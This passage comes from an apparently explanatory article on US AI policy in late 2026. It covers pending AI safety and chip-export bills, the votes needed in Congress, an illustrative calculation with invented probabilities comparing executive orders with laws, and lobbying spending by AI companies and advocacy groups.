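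The attack was also a fair test of Green-Lowe's plan to prepare for a crisis, and the preparation produced bills quickly but no votes. Members introduced two serious bills within days, and in September 107 House Democrats asked the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, quoted the California Democrat Sam Liccardo as saying, "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet."

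| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Split into separate bills; some cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. In late November Obernolte still hoped to pass the legislation before January 3 |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it, so far without Obernolte's agreement |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In the House Homeland Security Committee in late November; Lieu wants it passed before January 3 |

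Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will be in a better position to do so, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-ranking post. Moran will help lead a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety and innovation, which already has more than two dozen members.

Democrats will still need Republican votes. Lau and colleagues put them at 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 that most bills need, and at least 259 in the House. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. A law will therefore need support from both parties to pass at all in 2027, and that support is also a way to make it last. At a panel on December 1, the head of a technology trade group expected some federal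 action but doubted it would be comprehensive. Fiefia and a privacy advocate did not expect Congress to pass a comprehensive law within a year.

Congress may move sooner on chips. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, on December 3 the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to add three bills on sales to China to the annual defence package. One would restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips, another would require ways to track exported chips, and the third would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century, so the bills don't need separate votes. They are also politically easier to pass than safety rules, because Trump himself says China shouldn't get Nvidia's most advanced chips. If they pass, a later president who disagrees will have to ask Congress to change the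 law.

### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows why advocates might choose an executive order even though laws last longer. All the probabilities here are invented. Suppose that a president has a 60% chance of issuing an order at the start of a four-year term, and that the order has a 20% chance of surviving into the next president's term. Over the two terms, it gives

0.6 × (4 + 0.2 × 4) = 2.88 expected years of policy.

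Now suppose that a law has only a 15% chance of passing, but a 90% chance of surviving the change of president. It gives

0.15 × (4 + 0.9 × 4) = 1.14 expected years.

The executive order gives more expected years despite its short life. A law that passes gives 7.6 expected years, so its chance of passing would have to be above about 38% (2.88 ÷ 7.6) to beat the order's 2.88.

The result depends heavily on timing. Biden signed his order with about 1.2 years of his term left. If both policies started at that point, the law would need only a 25% chance of passing to match the order. Over a longer period, the law needs even less. If survival rates stay the same at every change of term, a law with a 15% chance of passing overtakes the order after seven terms, or 28 years.

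| Invented case | Expected years from the order | Expected years from the law | Chance of passing the law needs to match the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two terms, both start on the first day | 2.88 | 1.14 | 38% |
| Two terms, both start as late as Biden's order | 1.20 | 0.72 | 25% |
| Seven terms, both start on the first day | 3.00 | 3.13 | 14% |

Someone who expects the greatest danger within a few years should therefore care less about how long a policy lasts than someone planning for decades.

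The calculation also counts a year of one policy as equal to a year of the other. Biden's order required reports, while the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt a dangerous model. In the first case, the law would be the better choice if each year under it did about two and a half times as much good as a year under the order. That is plausible for the FRONTIER Act as written. But sponsors often weaken a bill to get it passed, as Wiener and Bores had to do, so a stronger law usually has a smaller chance of passing.

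Green-Lowe's main worry was that the order would make a law less likely. That effect couldn't reverse the result in this example, because even if the order cut the law's chance from 15% to zero, advocates would lose 1.14 expected years and gain 2.88. His argument would hold only with a longer horizon, a much stronger law or a better chance in Congress.

The 20% survival rate isn't fixed either. Trump's 2020 requirement that agencies list their uses of AI outlasted Biden's presidency. An order has a better chance of lasting if people in the other party have publicly supported it, so advocates could follow much of Green-Lowe's advice while still working through the White House.

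A 90% survival rate on paper also doesn't guarantee that a law will work. The administration has withheld foreign aid that Congress approved, and even if Congress tripled or quadrupled CAISI's budget, the administration would still choose its director. Bad laws can also last, so advocates who accepted permanent preemption in exchange for weak federal rules might need years to undo it.

### Lobbying money

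Work in Congress also takes money and staff, and companies have more of both. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic almost tripled its spending on federal lobbying and OpenAI nearly doubled its own, for a combined $5.75 million. In a Common Dreams article, the Guardrails campaigners counted 234 lobbyists retained to work on AI by technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. That is one lobbyist for every 2.3 of the 535 members of Congress, not one for every 1.5 as the article states.

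Advocates' spending is harder to establish. Longterm Wiki lists an undated figure of $2.1 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the most prominent safety groups in Washington. At their 2026 rate, Anthropic and OpenAI together would spend that in less than ten weeks. But the companies don't all want the same thing, and Anthropic has supported some of the rules that safety groups want.

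Money doesn't always decide the outcome. In 2025 Nvidia, with help from the White House, got an earlier chip bill removed from the defence package. Its sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. A year later his new bill made it into the package after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a customer suspected of helping China obtain restricted chips. Governors and attorneys general who opposed the 2025 ban on state laws also helped change Blackburn's mind, though they don't appear in lobbying totals.

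Small advocacy groups have trouble surviving until such an opportunity comes. After the movement's traditional donors declined to keep funding the Center for AI Policy, Green-Lowe appealed for donations and warned that the group would close within 30 days without more money. He had an obvious interest in saying that donors should spend more on advocacy. But he was probably right that closing the group would damage its relationships with congressional offices, and his plan for a crisis depended on those relationships.
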